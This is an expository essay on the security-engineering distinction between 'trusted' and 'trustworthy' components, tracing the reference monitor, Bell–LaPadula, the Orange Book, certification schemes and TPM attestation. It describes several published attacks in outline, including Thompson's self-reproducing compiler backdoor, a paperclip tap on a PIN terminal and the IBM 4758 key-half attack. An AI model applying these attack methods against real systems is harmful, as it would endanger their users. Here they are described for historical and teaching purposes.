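# Trusted versus trustworthy in security engineering and in talk of "trusted AI"

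## What "trusted" and "trustworthy" mean in security engineering

In security engineering, a trusted component is one that a system's security depends on, and a trustworthy component is one that will do its job. In everyday English the two words are near synonyms, and both are compliments. Security engineers keep them apart because a system can depend heavily on a part that is not trustworthy. The distinction took its technical form in American military computing, above all in a 1980s standard nicknamed the Orange Book. It has become awkward again now that AI companies apply "trusted" to models, testers and customers.

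In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, Ross Anderson (2020) gives short definitions that he credits to the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted system or component is "one whose failure can break the security policy", and a trustworthy one is "one that won't fail". His example is an NSA employee seen in a toilet stall at Baltimore Washington International airport selling key material (the secret values that encryption relies on) to a Chinese diplomat. Unless the agency authorised the sale, Anderson writes, the man is "trusted but not trustworthy".

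The agency's secrets depend on this man both before he goes to the airport and while he is in the stall. "Trusted" describes that position, so anyone could tell he is trusted from a list of who holds which keys, without knowing anything about his character. Safety engineers call a component critical if its failure could lead to an accident. "Critical" describes the same kind of position but is less misleading, because it doesn't sound like praise.

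Businesses also use "trusted" as a label for whatever deserves confidence, without saying what depends on it or what evidence supports that confidence. Anderson notes that for a manager, a trusted system may be one that won't get him fired if somebody hacks it, or one that the company can insure. When Anderson means an approved or an insured system, he uses those words. Others have gone further and argued for dropping "trust" from the technical vocabulary altogether.

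### The terms behind the definitions

Both definitions depend on a security policy, a short statement of what a system must guarantee. In Anderson's banking example, credits and debits must be equal in each transaction, and two managers must authorise any transaction over $1,000,000. Nobody can say whether a part's failure would break the policy until someone has written the policy down. Policies vary with a system's purpose. Fred Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, contrasts a store of top-secret documents, which must keep adversaries from learning the contents, with a bank's account system, which must change balances only in response to particular events such as deposits and fees. A disk that leaks its contents breaks the document store's policy but may leave every bank balance correct.

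A threat model is the list of attackers and failures that a design should withstand. Schneider wants designers to settle it before they think about defences, since otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary. For example, according to Anderson's chapter, the main threat to a bank's core bookkeeping is its own staff, and banks dismiss about one percent of branch staff each year, mostly for petty dishonesty. Banks therefore match debits and credits, require a second signature on large transfers, and make staff take vacations during which they have no access to the bank's systems. A bank that planned only for outside hackers would lack these controls.

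Assurance is the evidence that a component will do its job. Anderson describes it as the amount of reliance one can place on a mechanism. The quality of this evidence varies, and Schneider ranks arguments about the system itself above arguments about the people who built it or the process they followed. A developer's certificate is easy to produce and involves little knowledge of how the particular program works.

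The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work for the security policy to hold, including hardware, software, configuration files, and the office procedures around them. "Trusted" here means only that the policy depends on these parts. Schneider advises keeping the TCB small and simple so that people can understand it and feasibly build an assurance argument for it. Given two designs that do the same work, he would choose the one with the smaller and simpler TCB.

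A single point of failure is a part whose failure is enough to break the whole system. *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), a guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, the largest American processor of medical claims. In February 2024 the attackers got in through a remote-access server that required only a password. Claims processing broke down across the country, hospitals reported losing over $1 million in revenue a day, and the attackers compromised the health information of more than 100 million people. The server was a weak point for the company, which was itself a weak point for American healthcare, though most patients had presumably never heard of it.

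### A test for dependence

A component is trusted if it could break the security policy by misbehaving, regardless of how anyone feels about the component. How likely it is to misbehave affects only whether it is trustworthy.

Dependence and reliability are separate, so all four combinations of them occur. The table gives examples from an ordinary laptop whose policy is that only the owner may read the files and messages on it.

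| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | A disk-encryption program with a published design and years of outside review | A browser extension from an unknown developer, with permission to read every page the owner opens |
| **Not trusted** | A thoroughly tested calculator that has no access to files or to the network | A café's Wi-Fi router of doubtful origin, carrying only messages that the laptop has already encrypted |

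People tend to overlook the calculator. It is sound, and calling it "untrusted" means only that this policy doesn't depend on it. The café router might be malicious, but it still cannot break the policy. The browser extension is the dangerous case, even though it is in the same row as the encryption program, which the owner has good reason to like.

Security vocabulary does not always separate dependence from evidence. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference document for people who write internet standards, has two entries for "untrusted process". The first is about dependence and describes a component that cannot affect the system's security however badly it behaves. The second is about evidence and describes a component that nobody has examined, and that engineers must therefore assume to be hostile. The calculator is untrusted only in the first sense and the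 browser extension only in the second, so it would be a serious mistake to assume that the extension is harmless because it is called "untrusted".

### The test on a small payroll system

A hypothetical company of forty people pays salaries once a month. Its policy has three clauses. Money goes only to staff, in the amounts in their contracts. Only the payroll clerk and two directors may read the salary list. If the office burns down, salaries still go out within a week. The system consists of a staff database; a payroll program that reads the database and writes a payment file for the bank; the two directors, who must both approve each file; and a nightly backup to a rented server. A screen in the kitchen also shows the date of the next payday.

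Somebody could alter the payroll program to pay a forty-first employee who does not exist. If the directors approve each payment by reading a summary that the program prints, the altered program can print forty names and send the bank forty-one. Both directors would sign, so one program can defeat both approvals. If the directors instead read the payment file on the bank's own site and compare it with a staff list that they keep themselves, the worst the program can do to the first clause is to write a file that they reject. The program is no more reliable than before, but the first clause now depends on the bank's site and the directors' list instead. The program can still leak every salary, so for the second clause it remains as trusted as before.

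By this test, the two directors are trusted with the payments only as a pair. If one tries to steal, the other refuses to sign and the money stays where it is. This is the purpose of a two-person rule, and it works only as long as the two judge separately.

Whether the company relies on the backup server to keep the salary list secret depends on where the encryption happens. If the office sends plain copies, a dishonest host can read the list. If the office encrypts the copies first and keeps the key, the host learns nothing useful, but it can still delete everything, so the third clause depends on the host either way. In Schneider's similar example, a word processor that encrypts its documents before saving them relies on the file system only to keep them intact. If the payroll company keeps its only copy of the key in the office, the fire destroys the key as well as the computers, and the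 backups are worthless. So the company puts a second copy in a director's house, and now the second clause depends on the lock on that director's desk.

The kitchen screen is harmless while its software runs on its own small computer. If the technician who installed it ran that software on the payroll machine under the administrator's account, it could at worst read or rewrite the staff database. The software would then be part of the trusted computing base (TCB), even though its job would be as trivial as before. Shirey's definition of a trusted process fits this case because it depends only on privileges. A process is trusted if its access would let it violate the security policy, through malice or by accident.

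Calling a system trusted is not very informative without saying who trusts it, to do what, against which failures, and on what evidence. The forty employees depend on the rented server although none of them chose it. They depend on it to preserve copies and perhaps also to keep them secret. The server may survive a broken disk but offer no protection against an intruder who scrambles the copies and demands a ransom. The company's only evidence may be the host's good name, or it may have restored last month's data onto a spare machine and checked the result. *Putting Trust in Security Engineering*, a later column by Schneider in Communications of the ACM, calls a maker's reputation a weak, "axiomatic" basis for trust because the reputation has nothing to do with the artifact itself.

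Whether a system is trustworthy also depends on where one draws its boundary. Anderson counts six meanings of "system", from a single product up to the product together with its infrastructure, staff, managers and customers. Vendors and evaluators mostly work with the narrower meanings, while businesses have to deal with the wider ones. A payroll program might pass every inspection as a product and then go to a company whose directors sign documents without checking them.

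### How failures combine

Some arithmetic shows why engineers worry about the number of trusted parts. Suppose a policy holds only if ten parts all work, and each fails with probability 1% in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.904. So the policy fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or 9.6%.

With three such parts, the figure is 3.0%. To bring the ten-part system back down to about 1%, each part would have to fail only 0.1% of the time. This is the numerical case for a small TCB, and it assumes that the parts fail independently. If the ten parts tend to fail together, the total is somewhat lower, but never below the 1% for a single part.

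Redundant checks work the other way. If two checks each miss a problem 1% of the time, and a bad payment gets through only when both miss it, then independence gives

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%,

which is one in ten thousand. A great deal hangs on the word "independence". Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards that share a dependency. The Norwegian reliability engineer Marvin Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items were exposed to it. Finding coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities: the same software, the same maintenance staff, the same procedures, the same location. One of his examples has two pressure sensors that should both detect high pressure. Each can break on its own. But they draw from a common tap, and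 if solids plug the tap, both go blind. The failures need not even coincide. In a room full of gas detectors, rising humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, though long intervals may separate one failure from the next.

A rough way to put this into numbers is the beta-factor method, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes for users of its reliability software. The analyst assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to shared causes and treats the remainder as random. Let β be a tenth. Of the 1% failure probability, 0.1% is now shared, and 0.9% belongs to each check separately. Both checks fail together with probability

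0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 0.11%.

That is about eleven times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third check of the same kind would lower the total only from 0.108% to 0.100%. If one check has missed something, the chance that the other has missed it too is about 11%, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. Even a β of one in a hundred roughly doubles the independent figure. The two payroll directors who read the same printed summary are far worse off, since their β for an attack on the program is close to one.

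NASA's *HR-31* requires space systems to survive at least one failure without catastrophe, and it comes with a note that redundancy alone does not meet the requirement. Similar spares can fail together when something unanticipated happens, while dissimilar ones can do much better. Schneider observes that separate machines with only narrow links between them tend to fail independently, but an attack that works on one copy would likely work on the others. Failures caused by an attacker do not occur at random 1% of the time. The percentages above are therefore best read as a guide to how a design behaves under accident, and as optimistic when someone is attacking it.

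### Trust as belief, and the trouble with "won't fail"

In the column, Schneider offers a respectable alternative to Anderson's usage, in which to trust a component is to assert a belief that it will behave as expected despite attacks or failures. Trust in this sense is held by a person and can be well or badly founded. In his 2007 chapter, Schneider had instead used the dependence sense, in which one component trusts another if it depends on it, and had warned that "Being trusted is not the same as being trustworthy." Shirey's glossary also mixes the two usages. It defines trust as a "feeling of certainty" and describes a system's security as depending on the flawless operation of its trusted components. It then defines a trusted system as one that operates as expected despite errors and attacks, which is roughly what Anderson means by trustworthy.

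The two usages differ in the case of the NSA employee. His superiors stop believing in him as soon as they learn about the airport, but the agency's secrets still depend on him until somebody changes the keys. The usages also differ for parts that nobody has thought about. The payroll company trusts the kitchen screen with everything in the dependence sense, but does not trust it in the belief sense, because it has no beliefs about the screen. Anderson's sense is better for finding hidden dependence. Schneider's is useful because people can ask for the reasons behind a belief, and he points out that evidence that convinces one person may not convince another.

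On either usage, "won't fail" is an ideal. Testing every possible input is infeasible even for simple components, so testers choose some and assume that they chose well. Schneider wrote in 2007 that strong assurance for systems of even moderate size was far beyond the state of the art. Shirey's definition is more practical. It says that a trustworthy system warrants trust because somebody can validate its behaviour convincingly, for instance by formal analysis or code review. In practice, calling a component trustworthy means that there is good evidence it won't fail.

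Evidence of trustworthiness always concerns a particular policy. Anderson recalls that the airport screeners on September 11, 2001 did the job their policy set them, which was to keep out guns and explosives. The hijackers carried knives, which that policy permitted if the blades were no longer than three inches.

It is also relative to a threat model. A bank card and a PIN protect an account well against a thief who steals a wallet, but Schneider notes in a footnote that a kidnapper usually gets both. He also gives the example of Spectre, an attack on the processors in ordinary computers. To save time, a processor may carry out instructions before determining whether the program needs them, and reverse them if it doesn't. The reversed work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can recover a secret from these traces by measuring how long later operations take. Designers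 had assumed that no program could extract information from the reversed work.

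## 1970–1985: "Trusted" becomes a technical term for what a system depends on

Spectre is a recent version of a problem the US military faced in the 1960s, when it began to run several people's programs on one computer at the same time and had to keep one person's program from reading another's data. Older machines ran one job after another, so an agency could protect its secrets by locking the computer room and vetting the staff. On a time-sharing machine, many users' programs sat in main memory together, and the users typed at terminals that might be in other buildings. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the first authoritative statement of the problem to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the NSA told a conference that designers must regard users' programs as hostile.

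### Different clearances on one machine

Later that year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. Its classified report of February 1970, the Ware Report, applied the rules for paper documents to computers. The system would attach a classification to every file and a clearance to every user and terminal. Somebody with a Secret clearance could open files marked Secret, Confidential or Unclassified, but not Top Secret. Engineers call this rule "no read up".

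The task force did not believe that anyone could yet enforce it. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner singles out the task force's finding that the technology of the time could not protect classified data on a machine open to uncleared users. Operating systems were too large to test under every condition, and vendors had not designed them for security. The Air Force still wanted shared machines. Its Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews, and it wanted one computer to handle both kinds of mission. An Air Force data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data.

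Major Roger Schell of the Air Force thought that Ware's panel had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions, so in 1972 he commissioned another study. The result was *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* by James Anderson (1972), who is not the Anderson who wrote the textbook. His panel estimated that doing without secure systems cost $100 million a year. It also noted that "tiger teams", groups of experts whose job was to break in, had succeeded every time they attacked an existing system.

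### The reference monitor

The panel proposed to stop patching whole operating systems and instead put every security decision in one place, called a reference monitor. The monitor checks each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, the former chief scientist of the government's evaluation centre, quotes the panel's three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every access goes through it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

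If a program can rewrite the monitor's list, the list protects nothing. If the monitor checks programs that open a file but not programs that read the same part of the disk directly, an attacker will read the disk. And if the monitor is too big to analyse, nobody can know whether it has either fault. The panel added that if the monitor stops checking some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to analysis. The panel was already using the test for dependence from the payroll example.

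Schell called a working reference monitor a security kernel. The non-profit MITRE Corporation built the Air Force an early demonstration kernel with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Schaefer recalls researchers repeating, almost as a mantra, that if the "good guys" wrote the kernel, an adversary could write the rest of the operating system.

Critics objected that checking every access was slow. Designers compromised by checking when a program first asked for a file and then giving the program a reusable token. On most hardware, an owner who withdrew permission could not stop a program that already had its token. Schaefer also thinks the panel was wrong to assume that a small kernel would be a simple one, and the later standard changed the requirement to call for simplicity.

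### The Bell–LaPadula rules, step by step

A monitor needs rules. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE worked out the most influential set between 1972 and 1976. Their model has subjects, which are users and the programs acting for them, and objects, such as files. Give each one a level: 0 for Unclassified, 1 for Confidential, 2 for Secret and 3 for Top Secret. "No read up" then means that a subject may read an object only if

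level(subject) ≥ level(object).

On a computer this rule is not enough. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a borrowed program that tidies up reports. The program runs with her clearance, so it may read a Top Secret war plan. While tidying, it copies the plan into an Unclassified file, and the program's author, who has no clearance, reads the copy. Nobody has read above their level, because the analyst's program read at level 3 and the author read at level 0. A program that does hidden work like this alongside its visible job is called a Trojan horse. With paper, the military relied on cleared people not to retype secrets onto plain sheets, but nobody had cleared the program.

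Bell and LaPadula therefore added a rule that engineers call "no write down". If a subject reads object A while it can write to object B, then

level(B) ≥ level(A).

A is the war plan, at level 3, and B is the Unclassified file, at level 0. Since 0 is less than 3, the kernel refuses. It would refuse a well-behaved program too, so nobody has to inspect the program first. Under this rule, ordinary programs were untrusted in the harmless sense, like the calculator in the laptop example, because they could not copy a secret into a file at a lower level however badly they behaved.

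The model also has a table of permissions that lets a file's owner share it with particular people, within the limits of the other two rules. Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change obeys the rules, it stays secure. They thought this made security fairly simple to maintain. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a system that answers any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest level. After that nobody can read up, because there is nothing above to read, and McLean claimed that the theorem still holds. MacKenzie and Pottinger call it controversial whether this refutes the model. McLean's example shows at least that a proof about rules depends on someone having written the right rules, and Bell and LaPadula's did not forbid relabelling everything.

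### Programs allowed to break the rules

The rules were also too strict for a working computer. A print spooler, the program that queues everyone's documents for the printers, must run at level 3 to handle a Top Secret document. When a Confidential document arrives, the spooler has to write it to the queue for a Confidential printer, at level 1. Because this is a write down, the kernel blocks it and the document never prints.

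Designers let the spooler ignore "no write down" rather than build a separate printing path for each level. They gave the same exemption to programs that made backups or handled network connections, and called all of these programs "trusted subjects". The system relied on them never to mix information from different levels, and no rule stopped them from doing so. A faulty or malicious spooler could send the war plan to a printer in the lobby, which an ordinary word processor could not do. So "trusted" here meant "able to do damage". Programs got the exemption because the computer was useless without it, and showing that they deserved it was a separate job.

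According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the kernel of SCOMP, a secure minicomputer made by Honeywell, had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside the kernel had about 10,000 more. Checking only the kernel would have covered about half of the code the policy depended on. Lipner writes that systems without exceptions to the security model were unusable, but that the exceptions undermined the model's soundness.

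Some trusted parts could leak information even when they worked correctly. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared program can both open the same Unclassified file, and the system blocks writing while anyone is reading. The Top Secret program can signal by opening the file or leaving it alone, and the uncleared one can try to write and see whether the system blocks it. Each attempt passes one bit through what engineers call a covert channel, although the uncleared program never opens a secret file. Closing every covert channel would have meant giving up much of the sharing that made time-sharing worthwhile, so designers settled for slowing them down.

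In Schaefer's account, these troubles convinced researchers that they could no longer call such systems "secure", so they called them "trusted" and replaced "security kernel" with "trusted computing base" (TCB). This is one participant's memory, written decades later, but he notes that a MITRE report of October 1979 already used the newer term throughout. If he is right, "trusted" entered the official language as a weaker claim than "secure". The Anderson panel had wanted builders to keep the security kernel small, but a TCB can be any size, and Schaefer regrets that the vaguer term led people to abandon the demand for simplicity.

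### Rushby's separation kernel

John Rushby, a British computer scientist, proposed a different solution in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). He argued that the problem came from requiring the kernel to enforce a single policy over the whole machine. Programs like the spooler, which Rushby calls trusted processes, then have to break that policy, so a proof about the kernel no longer shows much about the system.

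His alternative starts by imagining that each user, the printer and the file store all have their own computers, connected by a few wires. It is then easy to see what each computer must do. A user's computer needs no special care, since it can only send messages down its own wires. The printer's computer must keep the documents it receives apart. Rushby then asks for a kernel that makes one real computer behave like this collection of separate ones. This separation kernel only keeps the simulated computers apart, except along the permitted channels, and enforces no policy about Secret and Top Secret.

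The spooler remains trusted in this design because it could still print a document in the wrong place, but it no longer breaks a rule that everything else must obey. It has its own short specification, which a reviewer can check without reading the rest of the system, and the kernel's specification is shorter too. However, separation depends on real hardware, and programs that share a processor can still affect each other's timing. Rushby's idea suited the machine-checked proofs of small kernels that researchers completed decades later.

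### The Orange Book's two kinds of trust

By the late 1970s the government had stopped trying to commission secure systems of its own and wanted computer companies to build them, so it needed a way to compare their products. In 1981 it set up a computer security centre inside the NSA, with Schell as deputy director. The centre wrote the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), which was published that August and became known as the Orange Book because of its cover. The Department of Defense (1985) issued a revised version as a department-wide standard in December of that year.

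The Orange Book calls the "security-relevant portions of a system" the trusted computing base (TCB), where "trusted" refers to dependence. The book also aims to let buyers assess "the degree of trust that can be placed in computer systems". Here "trust" refers to evidence, since it comes in degrees and a vendor can earn more of it. Systems in the lowest and highest classes both have a TCB, and users may depend on it just as heavily in either case, but users of a lowest-class system have far less reason to think it works.

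Joining the two ideas was an advance. An evaluator first had to identify the parts that mattered and then ask how good the evidence for them was. The classes run from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest, and each includes the requirements of the class below it.

| Class | What the system must do | What evidence the evaluators wanted |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing in particular | None; this is the class for systems that fail the others |
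| C1 | Identify users and let them control who shares their files | Tests showing that the controls work as documented and have no obvious way round them |
| C2 | Control access for each single user and log what each one does | Still mostly tests |
| B1 | Label data by level and enforce "no read up" and "no write down" | An informal model of the policy, and an explanation of how the controls satisfy it |
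| B2 | Apply the rules throughout the system and deal with covert channels | A formal model of the policy and a clearly structured design |
| B3 | Meet the reference monitor requirements | A convincing argument that the specification of the TCB fits the model |
| A1 | Essentially the same as B3 | A proof, using an approved software tool, that the specification fits the model |

An A1 system does almost nothing that a B3 system doesn't, but there is better evidence for it. At the lower levels, functions and evidence increase together. Schell had insisted on a single simple scale because procurement officers know how to write purchase specifications, not how to compare designs. But the scale had no level for a small device with one function and excellent evidence. It also didn't suit KVM/370, a kernel-based version of an IBM system that the first draft had named as a candidate for A1. According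 to Schaefer, KVM/370 met the architectural and proof requirements for A1 but would have received a D because it could not tell apart the individual users inside its virtual machines, which even C1 required. European governments later fixed this problem by grading functions and evidence separately, which gave buyers a more complicated choice.

Even at A1, the proof covered only the design, so programmers could still make mistakes when turning a proven specification into code. The drafts had a higher class, A2, that would have required proof of the code as well, but the version published in August 1983 omitted it because such proof was beyond the state of the art. MacKenzie and Pottinger report an estimate from the time that trained specialists could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and that fewer than 200 such people existed.

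Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the main theorem-proving programs, called the reliance on design proofs a "travesty". They wrote that a verified design is unworthy of trust until somebody shows that the running program implements it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI answered that a proof about code is useless if the specification is wrong, and that the best use of proof is to find flaws in the design early. Neumann is persuasive about where to spend scarce effort, but Boyer and Moore are right about what A1 evidence can support, because enforcement of a policy depends on the program that runs. On at least one project, the code changed so fast that the specialists derived the formal specification from the code, when the specification should have come first.

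### Why so few systems reached A1

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Four were at A1, five at B3 and six at B2. The other 61 were at B1 or below, 32 of them at C2.

The high classes were slow and expensive to reach. Work on Blacker, a set of devices to secure a military network, began in 1984, and it received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. SCOMP got its A1 rating in 1985 but sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a newer version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company gave up the formal proofs. Digital Equipment Corporation started planning an A1 kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 but reached full field tests only in late 1989. By then the hardware was old and customers were moving from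 shared machines to workstations. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the product because he thought the market was too small. Export controls had reduced it further.

Much of the delay came from disputes about words. Evaluators had to decide what counted as "security-relevant", which one of them defined in an online forum in 1988 as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Schaefer recalls that interpreting a single requirement could take weeks to years, and that the decisions always seemed to add new requirements. Vendors in the middle of a design could not get firm answers, and some ended projects because the hardware had become obsolete in the meantime. Schaefer, who had helped write the rules, reports that the authors often disagreed about what a term meant when evaluators asked them.

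Vendors wanted good ratings without slowing their products down. The centre evaluated products free of charge and put them on a list that vendors could cite in advertisements, and some developers lobbied over the drafts to protect their ratings. IBM's access-control product RACF was the draft's example of C2 but received a C1. Schaefer attributes this to customers who wanted to be able to turn off the log, while Lipner remembers a missing safeguard against leftover data in new files. Both say speed was the underlying reason. The centre also agreed to give products credit for individual features from higher classes. Schaefer opposed this because a vendor could then advertise a feature without the evidence that it worked.

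Buyers also treated the grade as a label. Many contracts specified A1 for systems where B1 would have sufficed because nearly every user had clearance for nearly all the data. At least one contract demanded A2, a grade that did not exist, to keep the system from becoming obsolete. Yet A1 evidence does nothing to stop information passing between two users at the same security level, because the policy it concerns is about levels. Schaefer could not persuade most of the centre's own managers to use the products on its list.

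Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their records than about disclosure, and few firms had anything like military clearances. In *Perspectives on Trusted Computer Systems*, a keynote speech in Queensland, Ware (1988) discussed what the private sector would have to do for security experts to meet its needs. Lipner concludes that government was too small a customer to change how vendors built products, and that the Orange Book did more harm than good. Schaefer still defends the Orange Book's small set of ranked classes and instead blames slow evaluations and a shortage of experienced people. Both men had a stake in the outcome, but they agree that few customers would pay for the strongest evidence.

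### The compiler that nobody listed

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, published his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It is about the compiler, the program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a back door that accepts a secret password. A reviewer who reads the login program's source code will find nothing, but the trick is still visible in the compiler's source code. A compiler is itself a program, translated by an older copy of the compiler. So the attacker also makes the altered compiler add both tricks whenever it recognises that it is translating a compiler. The attacker uses it once to produce a working copy and then deletes the tricks from the source code.

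From then on, the back door appears even though the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler from its clean source code must use the existing compiler, which puts the tricks back. Reading more source code does not help, because the fault exists only in the compiled copy.

Thompson's compiler is trusted in the security sense, and so is the compiler that built it. But someone listing the TCB of a login system could easily include the login program, the operating system and the hardware and leave out a compiler that ran years earlier in another building. Some of the people who wrote the Orange Book, and some of its customers, took the risk of sabotage during development seriously. Digital's team kept its development machine in a locked cage and off the company network. The cage protected the tools inside it from later tampering, but not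 from sabotage that had happened before they arrived. The draft requirements for class A2, which was dropped, had included an examination of compilers.

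## 1985–2011: Certificates, chips and website seals sold as "trusted"

Buyers had come to treat Orange Book grades as labels. At a software certification workshop that the US National Academies reported on in 2004, one panelist said of systems rated C2 that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." By then the market for such assurances had spread well beyond the military. Banks bought certified card terminals, computer makers fitted "trusted" chips, and websites displayed privacy seals to visitors who never saw the evidence behind them.

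### Product certificates and the people who paid for them

Under the Orange Book, the NSA examined products for the agencies that would depend on them. European governments instead let the vendor hire a licensed commercial laboratory to examine the product. In the 1990s the United States and its allies replaced their national schemes with a joint one, the Common Criteria, and adopted the European arrangement.

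The Common Criteria also gave up using one policy for all systems. Each kind of product has a protection profile, a document that lists what such products must do and how much evidence an evaluator needs. There are seven levels of evidence, from EAL1, which requires only functional tests, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. This flexibility let the scheme cover smart cards, firewalls and the tags that identify household rubbish bins. But anyone could propose a profile, including the companies that would sell products under it, and a certificate shows only that a product met its profile. A 1999 profile for cash dispensers had no security policy, so it did not show which parts of the machine were trusted.

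Buyers still wanted certificates because they could not judge the products themselves. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a later chapter of his textbook, Anderson (2020) describes security as a "lemons market", in which bad products drive out good ones because customers cannot tell them apart. An independent examiner could in principle solve this problem, provided the examiner works for the customer.

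In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) examined certification in the payments industry. A vendor has every reason to choose a laboratory that asks few questions and finishes quickly. To guard against this, a government body read the laboratory's report and issued the certificate itself, and it could withdraw the licence of a laboratory that did poor work. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories that kept high standards complained of losing business.

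One of their cases is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their PINs. The relevant profile required such terminals to detect or defeat any device added to record PINs. A criminal could defeat the i3300 by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had enough room to hide a recording device. Nobody would tell the researchers which laboratory had passed the terminal, and they could not get the report. A licensed laboratory had examined it, but no government body had ever reviewed the work. The British banks' association, which ran this arrangement, called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", but vendors still called them certified.

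The IBM 4758 was properly evaluated and failed for a different reason. It was a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer on a card that stores a bank's keys and limits what anyone can do with them. It held the highest grade under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices, and had wire mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to protect it from anyone trying to open it. The evaluators covered the hardware and its core software, but not the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM program that ran on the module and enforced the rules about keys.

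The CCA handled two lengths of key. An attacker could find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility. A 112-bit key was far stronger, and consisted of a left half L and a right half R. It encrypted a message m in three steps,

E_L(D_R(E_L(m))),

where E means encrypting and D means decrypting with the 56-bit key shown beside it. If L and R are the same, the middle step undoes the first one and the result is ordinary 56-bit encryption. IBM could therefore support older equipment with the same method. The CCA would release a 112-bit key only after encrypting it under another 112-bit key, so that no single employee could ever read it.

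But the CCA did not bind the two halves of a key together. An attacker with access to the module could have it generate two 56-bit keys, find both by brute force, then combine them, one as L and the other as R. Because the halves differed, the module accepted the combination as a genuine 112-bit key and would encrypt the bank's other keys under it. The attacker, who knew both halves, could then decrypt them without touching the mesh or the resin. Finding the two short keys takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ guesses, whereas guessing a properly made 112-bit key could take up to 2¹¹². In 2001 the search took two days.

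The certificate covered the card but not the CCA, a trusted component on which banks depended at least as much. The Ware Report had anticipated this problem and questioned whether tests could show that the boundary between a certified and an uncertified part would hold. Besides a check of the design, it called for inspectors to examine each installation, including the office procedures around it, and to return periodically. The Common Criteria and FIPS 140 kept only the design check.

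Payments also differ from military secrets in who bears the loss. The Ware Report assumed that one agency would own the system, commission the tests and suffer if they were poor. When money disappears from a bank account, the bank, the shop, the card company and the customer argue over who bears the loss. According to Murdoch and colleagues, banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence that their systems worked and that the customer must therefore have been careless or dishonest, often without disclosing the certification report. The researchers had dealt with some of these disputes, and Murdoch helps victims of fraud, so the account comes from one side. They also picked known failures, which don't show how often certified devices fail. But the incentive they describe does not depend on the number of cases. Anderson concluded that schemes like the Common Criteria had "ended up acting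 as a liability shield".

### What the Trusted Computing chip records

In 1999 a group of companies founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, later the Trusted Computing Group, to make personal computers safer on the internet. Its main product is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip, now in most PCs, that helps a computer produce evidence about which software it has started.

A PC starts in stages, each of which loads the next. Before a stage hands over control, it computes a fingerprint of the next stage's code, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the code, and sends this fingerprint to the chip. The chip keeps a running value in a register. No program can simply write a value there. It can only ask the chip to mix in a new fingerprint, which the chip does by computing

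new value = H(old value, fingerprint),

where H is the function that makes fingerprints. Suppose the machine loads stages A, B and C, with fingerprints a, b and c. The register ends up holding H(H(H(0, a), b), c). If malicious software has replaced B, then b is different and so is the final value. The malicious software can send the chip further fingerprints once it is running, but in practice it cannot find any that bring the register back to the expected value.

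The chip can then sign the value and a fresh random number, chosen by whoever is asking, with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. This process, called attestation, could let a bank check a customer's laptop before accepting a payment. The chip can also lock an encryption key and release it only when the register holds a particular value, so a stolen laptop with altered start-up software cannot unlock its disk.

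Attestation identifies software without assessing it. If B has a bug, the chip reports the correct fingerprint of the buggy B. If an attacker exploits the bug after start-up, the register does not change. The bank would still need some other source to know whether B is any good.

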